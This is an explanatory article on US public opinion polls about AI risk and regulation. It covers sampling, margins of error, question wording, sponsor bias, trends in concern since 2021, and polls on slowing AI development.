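# Public Opinion on AI Risk and Regulation: What the Polls Show

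## How AI opinion polls work and who runs them

Public opinion on AI risk and regulation is what ordinary people think about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and about what governments and companies should do to limit them. Nearly all the evidence comes from polls, in which a research organisation asks a thousand or more people a fixed list of questions and uses their answers to estimate what the whole population thinks. Most of these polls cover the United States, where campaigners and politicians cite them in the argument over whether Congress should regulate AI. The results often seem to contradict each other, sometimes because the pollsters interviewed different kinds of people, and sometimes because they asked questions that sound alike but differ in substance.

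Pollsters occasionally asked the public about AI and robots before 2018, but the usual starting point for polling on how society should govern AI is a University of Oxford survey. For that survey, reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the firm YouGov interviewed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. After reading a short definition of AI, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it, while 28% took neither side and 10% did not know. After the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, pollsters spent 2023 turning to questions that few of them had asked before, such as whether AI research should pause and whether AI could wipe out humanity. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies dated 2014 to 2023, but found a lack of good tracking studies, which repeat the same question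 over the years. Several regular series now exist. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times since November 2021 whether AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. Bentley University and the polling company Gallup run a yearly poll, whose latest results Semafor reported. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of the same core questions in one year, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* comes from a monitor that goes back at least to November 2024.

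### From a sample to a percentage

A poll's topline is the published list of its exact questions, with the overall percentage for each answer. It is the document to check behind any reported figure, because headlines and press releases shorten the questions, which can change their meaning.

A probability-based panel is a group of people whom a pollster recruits at random to take surveys, usually from lists of home addresses, so that almost everyone has a known chance of selection. NORC, a research institution at the University of Chicago, recruits its AmeriSpeak panel by contacting randomly chosen households by mail, by telephone and in person. Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel also consists of randomly selected adults, according to the center's *Methodology* (2026). Many of the people approached never take part. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), for a July poll by NORC and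 the Associated Press, reports a response rate of 7.4% after accounting for both refusals to join the panel and refusals to answer that survey.

An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up online, usually for payment. Panel companies find them through advertisements or consumer lists, so nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in the sample. Gallup uses such panels for some of its work because they are cheap and fast, though it also reports that research has consistently found probability-based samples more accurate. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), for example, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank, collected 1,007 interviews from opt-in panels in two days.

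Some pollsters don't use a panel, or rely on one only partly. Interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called randomly generated phone numbers. Fox News (2026) draws names at random from a national list of registered voters, reaches about three quarters of its respondents by phone, and texts the others a link. Both methods produce a probability-based sample.

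No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses, counting some respondents more than others. If college graduates make up half of a sample but a third of the population, each graduate counts as two thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a third. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting cannot correct for differences within a group, for instance if graduates who join paid panels think differently about technology from those who do not.

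The population a poll aims to represent matters as much as its sample. Most AI polls aim to represent all adults, but some cover only registered voters, and others only likely voters, the people the pollster expects to vote. Pollsters often identify likely voters by asking about past elections and interest in the next one. In AIPI's June 2026 sample of likely voters, 95% said they had voted in 2024, far more than among all adults. YouGov (2025), in its poll for *The Economist*, interviewed adult citizens, which excludes immigrants who have not naturalised. A figure for likely voters is a reasonable guide to electoral politics, but press releases sometimes wrongly present it as a figure for "Americans" in general.

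### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample will differ a little from the population by chance. The margin of error is the range within which a result would usually fall through this chance alone. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the share giving an answer, written as a fraction, and *n* is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if a pollster drew the sample again and again, about 95 in every 100 results would fall within the margin of the true figure. Pollsters usually quote a single margin for a whole poll by setting *p* to one half, which makes the margin as wide as it can be. ABC News prints the formula in that form, with .25 in place of *p*(1 − *p*), and then adds an adjustment for the design of the sample.

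*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 2026. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points at 95% confidence (1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,140)), but AP-NORC reported 2.9. Weighting and sample design account for the difference, because a sample in which some people count for more than others is noisier than a simple random sample of the same size. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a "design effect".

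A result of 47% in that poll would mean the true figure is probably between about 44% and 50%. Results for subgroups are much less certain. AP-NORC's July 2026 poll, with 1,165 respondents, had a margin of 3.7 points for all adults, but 5.4 for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents. Changes over time are also less certain, because both polls contain chance error. If two polls each have a margin of 2.9 points, the margin on the change between them is about 4 points, so a rise of two or three points may be due to chance.

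The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection with known chances, and Gallup points out that opt-in panels violate this assumption. Pollsters who use these panels still publish margins. AIPI gives 4.2 points for its survey of 1,007 likely voters. *AI Principles* (2026), a survey of 1,004 respondents from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives 4.7 points. Both margins are at least wider than the 3.1 points that the simple formula gives. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an earlier survey for FLI that reached 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel, reports a margin of 2.2 points, which is exactly what the simple formula gives with no allowance for weighting. No margin of error, on any kind of sample, covers errors caused by question wording or by respondents who do not represent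 the public.

### Question formats

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), from the June survey, contain examples of most of the formats that pollsters use on AI.

In a support/oppose question, the pollster describes a proposal and asks whether respondents support or oppose it. AIPI told respondents that White House officials were considering a formal safety review of the most advanced models, gave one argument for the idea and one against, and asked, "Do you support or oppose formal safety review for advanced AI models?" In response, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it. Some pollsters describe only the proposal, without the arguments.

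An agree/disagree item consists of a single statement, such as "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," with which 86% agreed and 6% disagreed. Respondents see no opposing position or drawbacks, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given (acquiescence).

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated positions. When AIPI asked people to choose between required government review of advanced models and voluntary review, 65% chose required review, 22% chose voluntary review, and 14% chose "not sure", an option that a strict forced choice would leave out. The result measures preference for one position over a particular alternative, so it can change considerably when the alternative changes. In the same survey, a temporary ban on more powerful AI easily beat no regulation but lost by a wide margin to mandatory safety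 measures.

Some poll questions use a scale to measure how strongly people feel. Quinnipiac asked "How concerned are you about AI" and offered four answers: very, somewhat, not so, or not at all. People with mixed feelings have to choose a side on that scale. Pew's question on excitement and concern includes a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% of adults chose in June 2026. A middle answer differs from "not sure", since a person can be firmly neutral. AIPI offered both on its excitement scale; 19% called themselves "totally neutral" and 6% were not sure. Leaving out "not sure" tends to make the public look more decided than it is. When Pew asked about the pace of AI, 16% of adults answered "not sure" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

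### Pollsters and sponsors

News organisations, universities and research centres pay for many of the regular polls. *The Economist* and CBS News each work with YouGov, which draws its samples from its own opt-in panel. Party-aligned groups and campaigning organisations pay for others. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, had the firm Global Strategy Group interview 1,000 registered voters about AI in December 2025.

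| Pollster | Sponsor | Kind of sample | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Pew itself | Probability-based panel | Adults |
| AP-NORC | Associated Press and NORC | Probability-based panel | Adults |
| Gallup | Bentley University, for the yearly AI poll | Gallup uses both probability-based and opt-in samples, depending on the study | Adults |
| Quinnipiac University | The university | Random telephone numbers, live interviewers | Adults |
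| YouGov | *The Economist* | Opt-in panel | Adult citizens |
| YouGov with CBS News | CBS News | Opt-in panel | Adults |
| Fox News | Fox News | Random draw from a voter list | Registered voters |
| Navigator Research | Navigator, a progressive project | Opt-in panel | Registered voters |
| AI Policy Institute | AIPI itself | Opt-in panels | Likely voters |
| Future of Life Institute | FLI itself | Web panels; text message and online panel in 2025 | Likely voters; adults in 2025 |
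| Business groups | Trade associations and companies, through hired firms | Varies | Varies |

Two of these sponsors, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), campaign for stricter rules on AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, an AIPI press release about a poll from September 2024, said that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that AIPI would fill that role. It also said AIPI meant to "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI's language has since changed. Its home page now speaks of "independent research and polling", and *New Polling*, a press release about two polls from early 2026, calls AIPI a research firm and describes a separate group, the AI Policy Network, as its "sister advocacy organization". FLI organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause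 in training the most powerful AI systems. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), FLI presented its own poll as "a clear mandate for policymakers".

Business groups that commission polls on AI, by contrast, tend to lobby for lighter rules, or for a single federal law in place of many state laws. Navigator offers "messaging guidance" on dozens of issues, including AI, and does not exist to promote any particular AI policy. The news organisations, Pew and the universities in the table do not campaign on AI regulation.

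A sponsor with a cause can still run an honest poll, but its influence is most likely to show in which questions it asks, how it words them and which results it puts in the headline. AIPI has made some effort to address this concern. It worked with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed California's SB 1047, to write its 2024 poll on the bill, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. The question included arguments from both sides, and 62% of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill while 25% opposed it. This is evidence against the idea that slanted wording alone produces AIPI's majorities. But Ball's help with the questions could not correct any bias in the sample, which again came from online panels.

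## Concern and excitement about AI

In most of these polls, concern means a general feeling about AI's growing place in daily life. This is vaguer than a judgement of how dangerous AI is, a forecast of harms such as job losses, or a view on whether the government should regulate it, and answers to these questions often differ. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 50% of American adults surveyed in June 2025 said they felt more concerned than excited about AI, while 57% rated its risks for society as high or very high. Feelings are an even poorer guide to policy preferences. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 40% of frequent AI users were hopeful about AI and 26% were anxious, yet 62% wanted more regulation.

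### Pew's series since 2021

Pew has the longest run of comparable answers. It asks, "Overall, would you say the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life ...", and respondents choose "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited" (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Pew varies the order of the first two answers, always puts "equally" last and does not offer "not sure". The age figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

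| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
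| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost the whole rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the "more concerned" share jumped 14 points in under eight months. Pew used the same wording both times, so the wording cannot explain the jump. (The 2021 version was longer and began by explaining what AI programs do, but the results were close to those of 2022.)

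Concern did not closely track how much people had heard about AI after ChatGPT came out, shortly before the December 2022 survey. In figures from Pew Research Center (2026), the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in that survey to 33% over the following months, and then to 47% by June 2025. Concern rose sharply during the first increase but held steady during the second, larger one. What people heard in early 2023, including news of the open letter calling for a pause, may have mattered more than how much they heard.

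Since 2023, the national figure for concern in Pew's surveys has stayed between 50% and 52%. The 2026 survey of 3,488 adults alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so differences that small could easily be chance. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. In 2022 the youngest adults were 16 points less concerned than the oldest, and by 2026 the gap was only 4 points. The share of under-30s who are more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. AIPI's June 2026 poll of likely voters conflicts with this, because its youngest voters were the least concerned, but Gallup's results for young adults point in the same direction as Pew's.

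### Signs of a worse mood in 2026

In its yearly poll with Bentley University, Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The question is about AI's effects more than people's feelings, and the answers have changed more than those in Pew's polls. The share answering "more harm" was 40% in 2023. It fell to 31% a year later, a drop that Gallup (2024) attributed mostly to people over 30, and was still 31% in Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), it had risen to 39%. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 36% to 47% between the last two polls, the largest increase in any age group.

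Quinnipiac University recorded a similar change. The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Pew's flat trend does not rule out such a shift, because its question does not measure how concerned people are. Someone who goes from slightly more concerned than excited to far more concerned gives the same answer both times. However, opinion may have mostly stopped worsening by the spring of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked mostly the same people in February–March and again in June–July about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years. The share expecting a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

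More people now expect job losses, too. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who think AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and only 5% expect more jobs. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 73% to 79% in one year. Adults under 30 used to be less pessimistic than people in mid-career, but the share of them expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in Pew's surveys and from 62% to 75% in Gallup's. People are less worried about their own jobs, but Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

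People who worry about AI taking jobs also tend to be pessimistic about AI in general. In a May 2026 poll for *The Economist* (YouGov, 2026), 74% of those who were very worried about AI replacing jobs that their families depend on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all. Which comes first is unclear, since someone who is pessimistic about AI in general will probably also worry about its effect on jobs. Navigator found that people who were uneasy about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, by 49% to 23%, while people with confidence in either were more hopeful than anxious, by 44% to 29%. Answers to these questions may therefore partly reflect how people feel about their finances and the economy.

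### Other questions about mood

The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters in June 2026 whether they were "more excited about growth in artificial intelligence or more concerned about the risks". On its five-point scale, 34% were mostly concerned and 22% somewhat concerned, while 13% were somewhat excited and 5% mostly excited. The word "risks" makes this question somewhat less about feelings and more about judging risk. YouGov, in the May poll of 1,549 adult citizens, asked whether people were "optimistic or pessimistic about the long-term impact of AI on society", with "not sure" as the only other answer. Navigator asked in October 2026 whether people were more anxious, more hopeful or equally both.

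Some pollsters ask about concern and excitement separately, as Quinnipiac did. *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), a report by the survey company Verasight, describes a June poll in which 1,690 adults agreed or disagreed with one statement about feeling anxious and another about feeling excited.

The last column of this table is the negative share divided by the positive share.

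| Poll | Negative | Positive | Middle answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 52% more concerned | 9% more excited | 37% equally both | 5.8 |
| Gallup with Bentley, 2026 | 39% more harm | 9% more good | 52% equal amounts | 4.3 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 56% concerned | 18% excited | 19% neutral | 3.1 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026, two questions | 80% concerned | 35% excited | None | 2.3 |
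| YouGov, May 2026 | 51% pessimistic | 25% optimistic | None (24% not sure) | 2.0 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026, daily life | 55% more harm | 34% more good | None | 1.6 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | 40% more anxious | 27% more hopeful | 26% equally both | 1.5 |
| Verasight, June 2026, two questions | 61% anxious | 48% excited | None | 1.3 |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and reached the same conclusion, but noted that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. The negative lead is therefore well established, but its size is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 1 to almost 6 to 1.

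Much of that spread comes from the middle answer. Gallup's ratio of negative to positive answers is almost three times Navigator's, yet the negative shares are nearly identical, at 39% and 40%. Over half of Gallup's respondents chose "equal amounts", which left very few on the positive side. A ratio with such a small denominator is also unstable. Pew's rose from 5.0 in 2025 to 5.8 in 2026, although neither of the shares behind it changed by more than chance could explain.

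Only 9% of Americans are more excited than concerned about AI, so Pew's headline figure that half are concerned does not mean the other half are at ease. If those who chose the middle answer really are equally concerned and excited, 89% of Americans feel at least as much concern as excitement, and 46% feel at least as much excitement as concern. People making different cases could quote either figure.

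Some of the people who answer "equally" may not feel much concern or excitement, since Pew's question has no option for the indifferent. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 11% ticked "indifferent". The most common choice was "cautious" (54%), followed by "concerned" (47%). "Curious" got 31%, "hopeful" 23% and "excited" 16%. Caution is milder than concern, and few of the other polls let people express it.

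Two 2026 polls give weak evidence that people who choose a middle answer on whether AI does more harm or good would lean slightly positive if they had to pick a side. Gallup offered a middle answer and Quinnipiac did not. Quinnipiac's "more harm" share was 16 points higher than Gallup's, and its "more good" share was 25 points higher. The evidence is weak because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup about AI's overall effect, and people tend to be more hopeful about themselves than about society.

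Asking about concern and excitement separately shows that some people feel both, an overlap that a single scale hides. In Quinnipiac's poll, 80% of respondents were concerned and 35% were excited, so at least 15% were both, and the true figure is probably higher. Strong feelings leaned even further toward concern, with 38% very concerned and only 6% very excited.

### What people are concerned about

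Pew's June 2025 survey asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. Another 18% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is true, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses. The 17% who mentioned control make up about 10% of all adults.

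People also express worry about human abilities when pollsters ask about it directly. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that about half of adults in the same survey said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively and to form meaningful relationships. Verasight found that 72% agreed that AI threatens human connection, though the agree/disagree format may have raised the figure, since people tend to agree with statements put to them. Large majorities expect job losses when asked directly, but job losses are not among the four reasons Pew describes from the open-ended answers.

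The order of concerns is different when polls list possible harms. Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact over ten years in 13 areas, split between its two 2026 surveys. Respondents were most negative about personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative impact and 6% a positive one. Children's safety online (61% to 11%) and jobs (58% to 12%) came next. Navigator's respondents picked their top two concerns from a list, and 44% chose safety and security. That item covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the result doesn't separate fear of scams from fear of extinction. The economy and the impact on society, which included fake content and dependence on AI, each got 35%. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that worries about the environment and education are increasing, mainly because of young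 adults.

### Concern alongside use and hope

People have adopted AI quickly despite their concerns about it. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, although Pew changed the question slightly between surveys. About a quarter of adults use chatbots every day. Many people use AI without trusting it much. In a Quinnipiac poll, 51% of adults said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time.

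One reason people are both concerned and excited is that they judge AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on others. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, while 31% expected a negative impact on their own lives and 23% a positive one. When YouGov asked about personal impact a few months later, answers were roughly even, at 37% positive and 35% negative. The same respondents were much more negative about AI's effect on the economy, at 17% positive and 41% negative. YouGov has found this pattern on many other subjects.

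Regular users of AI are more positive about it than other people. In Annenberg's June–July survey, 29% of heavy users said AI would be good for the country and 29% said it would be bad, compared with 9% and 54% of non-users. People who like AI are more likely to use it in the first place, so this gap doesn't show that use reduces concern. If use made people much more favourable, the spread of chatbots since 2024 should also have lowered Pew's figure for concern.

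Heavy users are also about as worried as non-users about privacy and jobs. 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on privacy, and 57% and 58% expected the same for jobs. But heavy users are more hopeful about some of AI's benefits. In Annenberg's earlier survey, 72% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Quinnipiac found a similar pattern when it compared people by how much they said they knew about AI. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 50% were very concerned and 12% very excited, compared with 31% and 3% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

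Of Annenberg's 13 areas, medical research was the only one in which more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. Half of Navigator's respondents put health and science among the two things about AI that made them most hopeful, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs. People were less optimistic about treatment than about research. Quinnipiac found adults almost evenly divided on health care, with 45% expecting more harm than good and 43% the reverse. When Quinnipiac asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted to rely on both together, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone.

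## Whether AI is developing too fast and should slow down

In the May 2026 poll for *The Economist*, 71% of adult citizens thought AI was developing too fast, but only 51% were pessimistic about its long-term effect on society, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). At least 20% therefore thought AI was developing too fast without being pessimistic about its long-term effect.

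Not everyone who thinks AI is developing too fast wants developers to slow down. Some may want more help for schools and workers struggling to keep up, while development continues as before. Others may support a slowdown until they hear that it could delay a medical treatment or help a rival country. Pollsters have asked separately whether AI is moving too fast, whether it should slow down, and whether people would accept a particular drawback of slowing down. Journalists often report the answer to one of these questions as if it answered another.

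### Is AI moving too fast?

In a February 2026 Pew survey, 63% of Americans said AI is advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace and 2% said too slowly, while 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. AP-NORC's September 2026 poll asked about the development of AI technology in the United States, and 64% answered too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the full results in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

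The two "too fast" figures are almost the same, but Pew's respondents had a way out that AP-NORC's apparently did not. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for people who were unsure. One way to put the polls on the same footing is to leave out Pew's "not sure" group and recompute the shares among people who gave a view:

63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%

The same calculation barely changes AP-NORC's figure, which becomes 65%. The table also includes a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that tracks attitudes to AI in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey.

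| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | None reported | 65% |

The recomputed 75% is probably higher than Pew would have found without a "not sure" answer. It assumes that unsure people would split the same way as everyone else if they had to choose, and AP-NORC's results suggest otherwise. If opinion did not change between February and September, and the two questions were otherwise equivalent, then about 8 of Pew's 16 "not sure" points would have gone to "about right", 6 to "too slowly" and only 1 to "too quickly". Those assumptions are crude, but people without a firm view would plausibly settle on the middle answer. Based on Pew's numbers alone, the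 "too quickly" share in a poll without "not sure" could be anywhere from 63% to 79%.

The choice of method also determines whether opinion appears to have changed during 2026. The published figures show no change between February and September, but excluding people without a view produces a drop of 10 points. Neither result is good evidence about the trend, because the two pollsters offered respondents different answer options.

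Comparing the 2023 AIMS survey with Pew's from February 2026 is somewhat safer, since both let people say they were unsure. "Too fast" was 14 points higher in Pew's survey and "about right" was 11 points lower, while the unsure share was only 3 points lower. So "too fast" seems to have grown mostly because fewer people were satisfied with the current pace, and less because undecided people made up their minds. The 14-point difference is a rough estimate, however, because two organisations ran these surveys with different samples.

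YouGov's 71% is higher than the other two 2026 figures. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that opinion peaked in May, because YouGov surveyed citizens from an opt-in panel.

In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, as Labow reported. The margin of error is larger for a single party, so Republicans could have been evenly split. People under 30 were more likely than those aged 60 or over to say "too fast". When the poll appeared, according to Fortune, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and President Trump had objected because China might gain an advantage. Some of the gap between the parties may reflect Trump's position, though a single poll can't show that.

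Polls have also asked whether AI is developing faster than people expected, which measures surprise. In a March 2023 poll by the British firm Public First, 42% of American adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 35% said about as quickly as expected and 6% said more slowly. By March 2026, a slight majority told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the pace was faster than they had expected. Someone delighted by the progress could say this too, so these figures are not evidence that people want AI to slow down.

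### Should development slow down?

Many of the most quoted figures on slowing down date from 2023, and they range from 33% to 82%. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected them in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which it updated until January 2024. The last three rows of this table come from one AIPI survey of 1,001 voters, which YouGov conducted in July 2023.

| Poll, 2023 | What respondents chose between | Slower | Faster, or against slowing | Current pace |
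|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | Slow AI development, continue at around the same pace, or accelerate it | 33% | 11% | 39% |
| Data for Progress, March | Agreeing with a message for slowing or a message against it | 56% | 35% | Not listed |
| AIPI, July | Agreeing or disagreeing that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% | Not listed |
| AIPI, July | "Slow down" development and deployment, or develop and deploy "more quickly" | 72% | 12% | Not listed |
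| AIPI, July | "Go slowly and deliberately", or "speed up development" | 82% | 8% | Not listed |

The lowest figure comes from the only question in the table that offered an answer for people content with the current pace. Public First (2023) interviewed 2,052 adults online, and more of them wanted AI to continue at around the same pace than wanted it to slow down. Among those who chose either slowing or accelerating, 75% chose slowing, which is much closer to AIPI's results. AIPI's question about slowing down or going "more quickly" had no obvious answer for people content with the current pace, and most of them may have chosen the more cautious option.

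The lack of a middle answer is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 33% and 72%. AIPI surveyed voters, while Public First surveyed all adults. Opinion also probably changed in the four months between the polls, which fell within a period when Pew found that concern rose sharply.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) summed up these polls by saying that most people "prefer slowing AI progress to accelerating it". This is accurate, but it does not mean that most people preferred slowing to carrying on as before. The article also cautioned that AIPI, Public First and Data for Progress may have agendas.

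AIPI's poll combined two views in one statement, that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed." The 62% who agreed could include both people who want AI research to end and people who want it to take a few years longer, so the result does not show how many held each view. People who wanted only a slight slowdown may have disagreed.

Later polling has distinguished slowing AI development from stopping it. The headline finding of the CBS News poll of September 2026 was that Americans want to "slow development but not stop it". This agrees with AI Impacts' finding three years earlier that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban. People who want AI to slow down should therefore not be counted as supporters of halting it.

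Support for slowing AI can also depend on whether a poll asks about supporting or opposing it. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the survey asked about opposing such regulation, 37% said they opposed it, which would leave at most 63% in favour. A likely reason for this gap of at least 8 points is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented. Even 63% is well above the 49% in the same survey who thought AI was developing too fast. Some people may want the government to slow AI down as a precaution, even if they don't object to its speed so far. Others may have responded mainly to the idea of regulation.

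The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that nearly three-quarters of adults supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI. This phrase combines speed and regulation, so a person who wants strict rules but does not mind fast progress could not answer on each separately. The result is therefore better evidence of support for caution in general than of a wish for a slower pace.

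### Where AIPI's 72% and 82% came from

Journalists and campaigners have quoted either 72% or 82% as the share of voters in AIPI's July 2023 poll who favour slowing AI down. Both figures are genuine, but they come from different questions in the poll.

On one question, 72% of respondents said "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", while 12% wanted to develop and deploy it more quickly. On a second question, which respondents answered after reading brief arguments, 82% said "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% said "We should speed up development".

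The confusion began with AIPI's press release for the poll, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, which said that 72% preferred slowing development down, compared with "just 8%" who preferred speeding it up. No question in AI Impacts' list has that pair of results. The release seems to combine 72% from one question with 8% from the other, which made the lead for slowing 64 points instead of 60. A misprint of 82% as 72% would produce the same pair, but this is less likely because the release's opening separately says that 72% want to slow down AI "development and usage", which closely matches the wording of the question about development and deployment. The release is inconsistent elsewhere too, giving the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another.

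News outlets then reported different versions of the result. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* said that 72% preferred slowing down, and gave 82% only for an unrelated result, the share of voters who did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* said that 82% preferred slowing down and 8% speeding up. Those two figures come from the same question, but the article misdescribed what it asked. In 2024, Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* still gave 82% as the share supporting "a slower development pace".

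The description matters more than the ten-point difference, because "slow down" means going slower than now, while "go slowly and deliberately" describes a way of working. Someone who thought AI companies were already careful could choose the second without wanting any change. "Deliberately" also makes the option sound sensible, and the alternative was to go even faster. The arguments that respondents read beforehand may have raised the figure as well, but the results don't allow their effect to be separated from that of the wording. The 72% is therefore the better measure of how many voters wanted AI to slow down in July 2023, although that question compared slowing down only with going faster.

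### What people would give up for a slower pace

The questions above did not mention what people might lose if development slowed, except in any arguments that AIPI and Data for Progress included. Two polls from 2025 asked people to weigh a slower or more careful approach against a benefit of speed, and large majorities favored caution.

Axios' *Americans to business* reports that 77% of Americans in the Axios Harris Poll 100 wanted companies to work slowly and get AI right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted faster breakthroughs, even if companies made mistakes along the way.

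In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI development, to manage potential risks to the United States, and rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that about 8 in 10 chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid progress.

The Axios Harris question is the fairer of the two in one respect, because it includes a drawback for each option: delayed breakthroughs for going slowly and mistakes for going quickly. But in the slow option, companies also "get it right the first time", which nobody can guarantee. Respondents compared a delay of unknown length with a product that works, and some would surely have answered differently if the slow option had also carried a risk of mistakes. The word "breakthroughs" is also abstract. It covers both a cancer drug that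 arrives three years late and a chatbot that improves more gradually, although the delayed drug is much worse.

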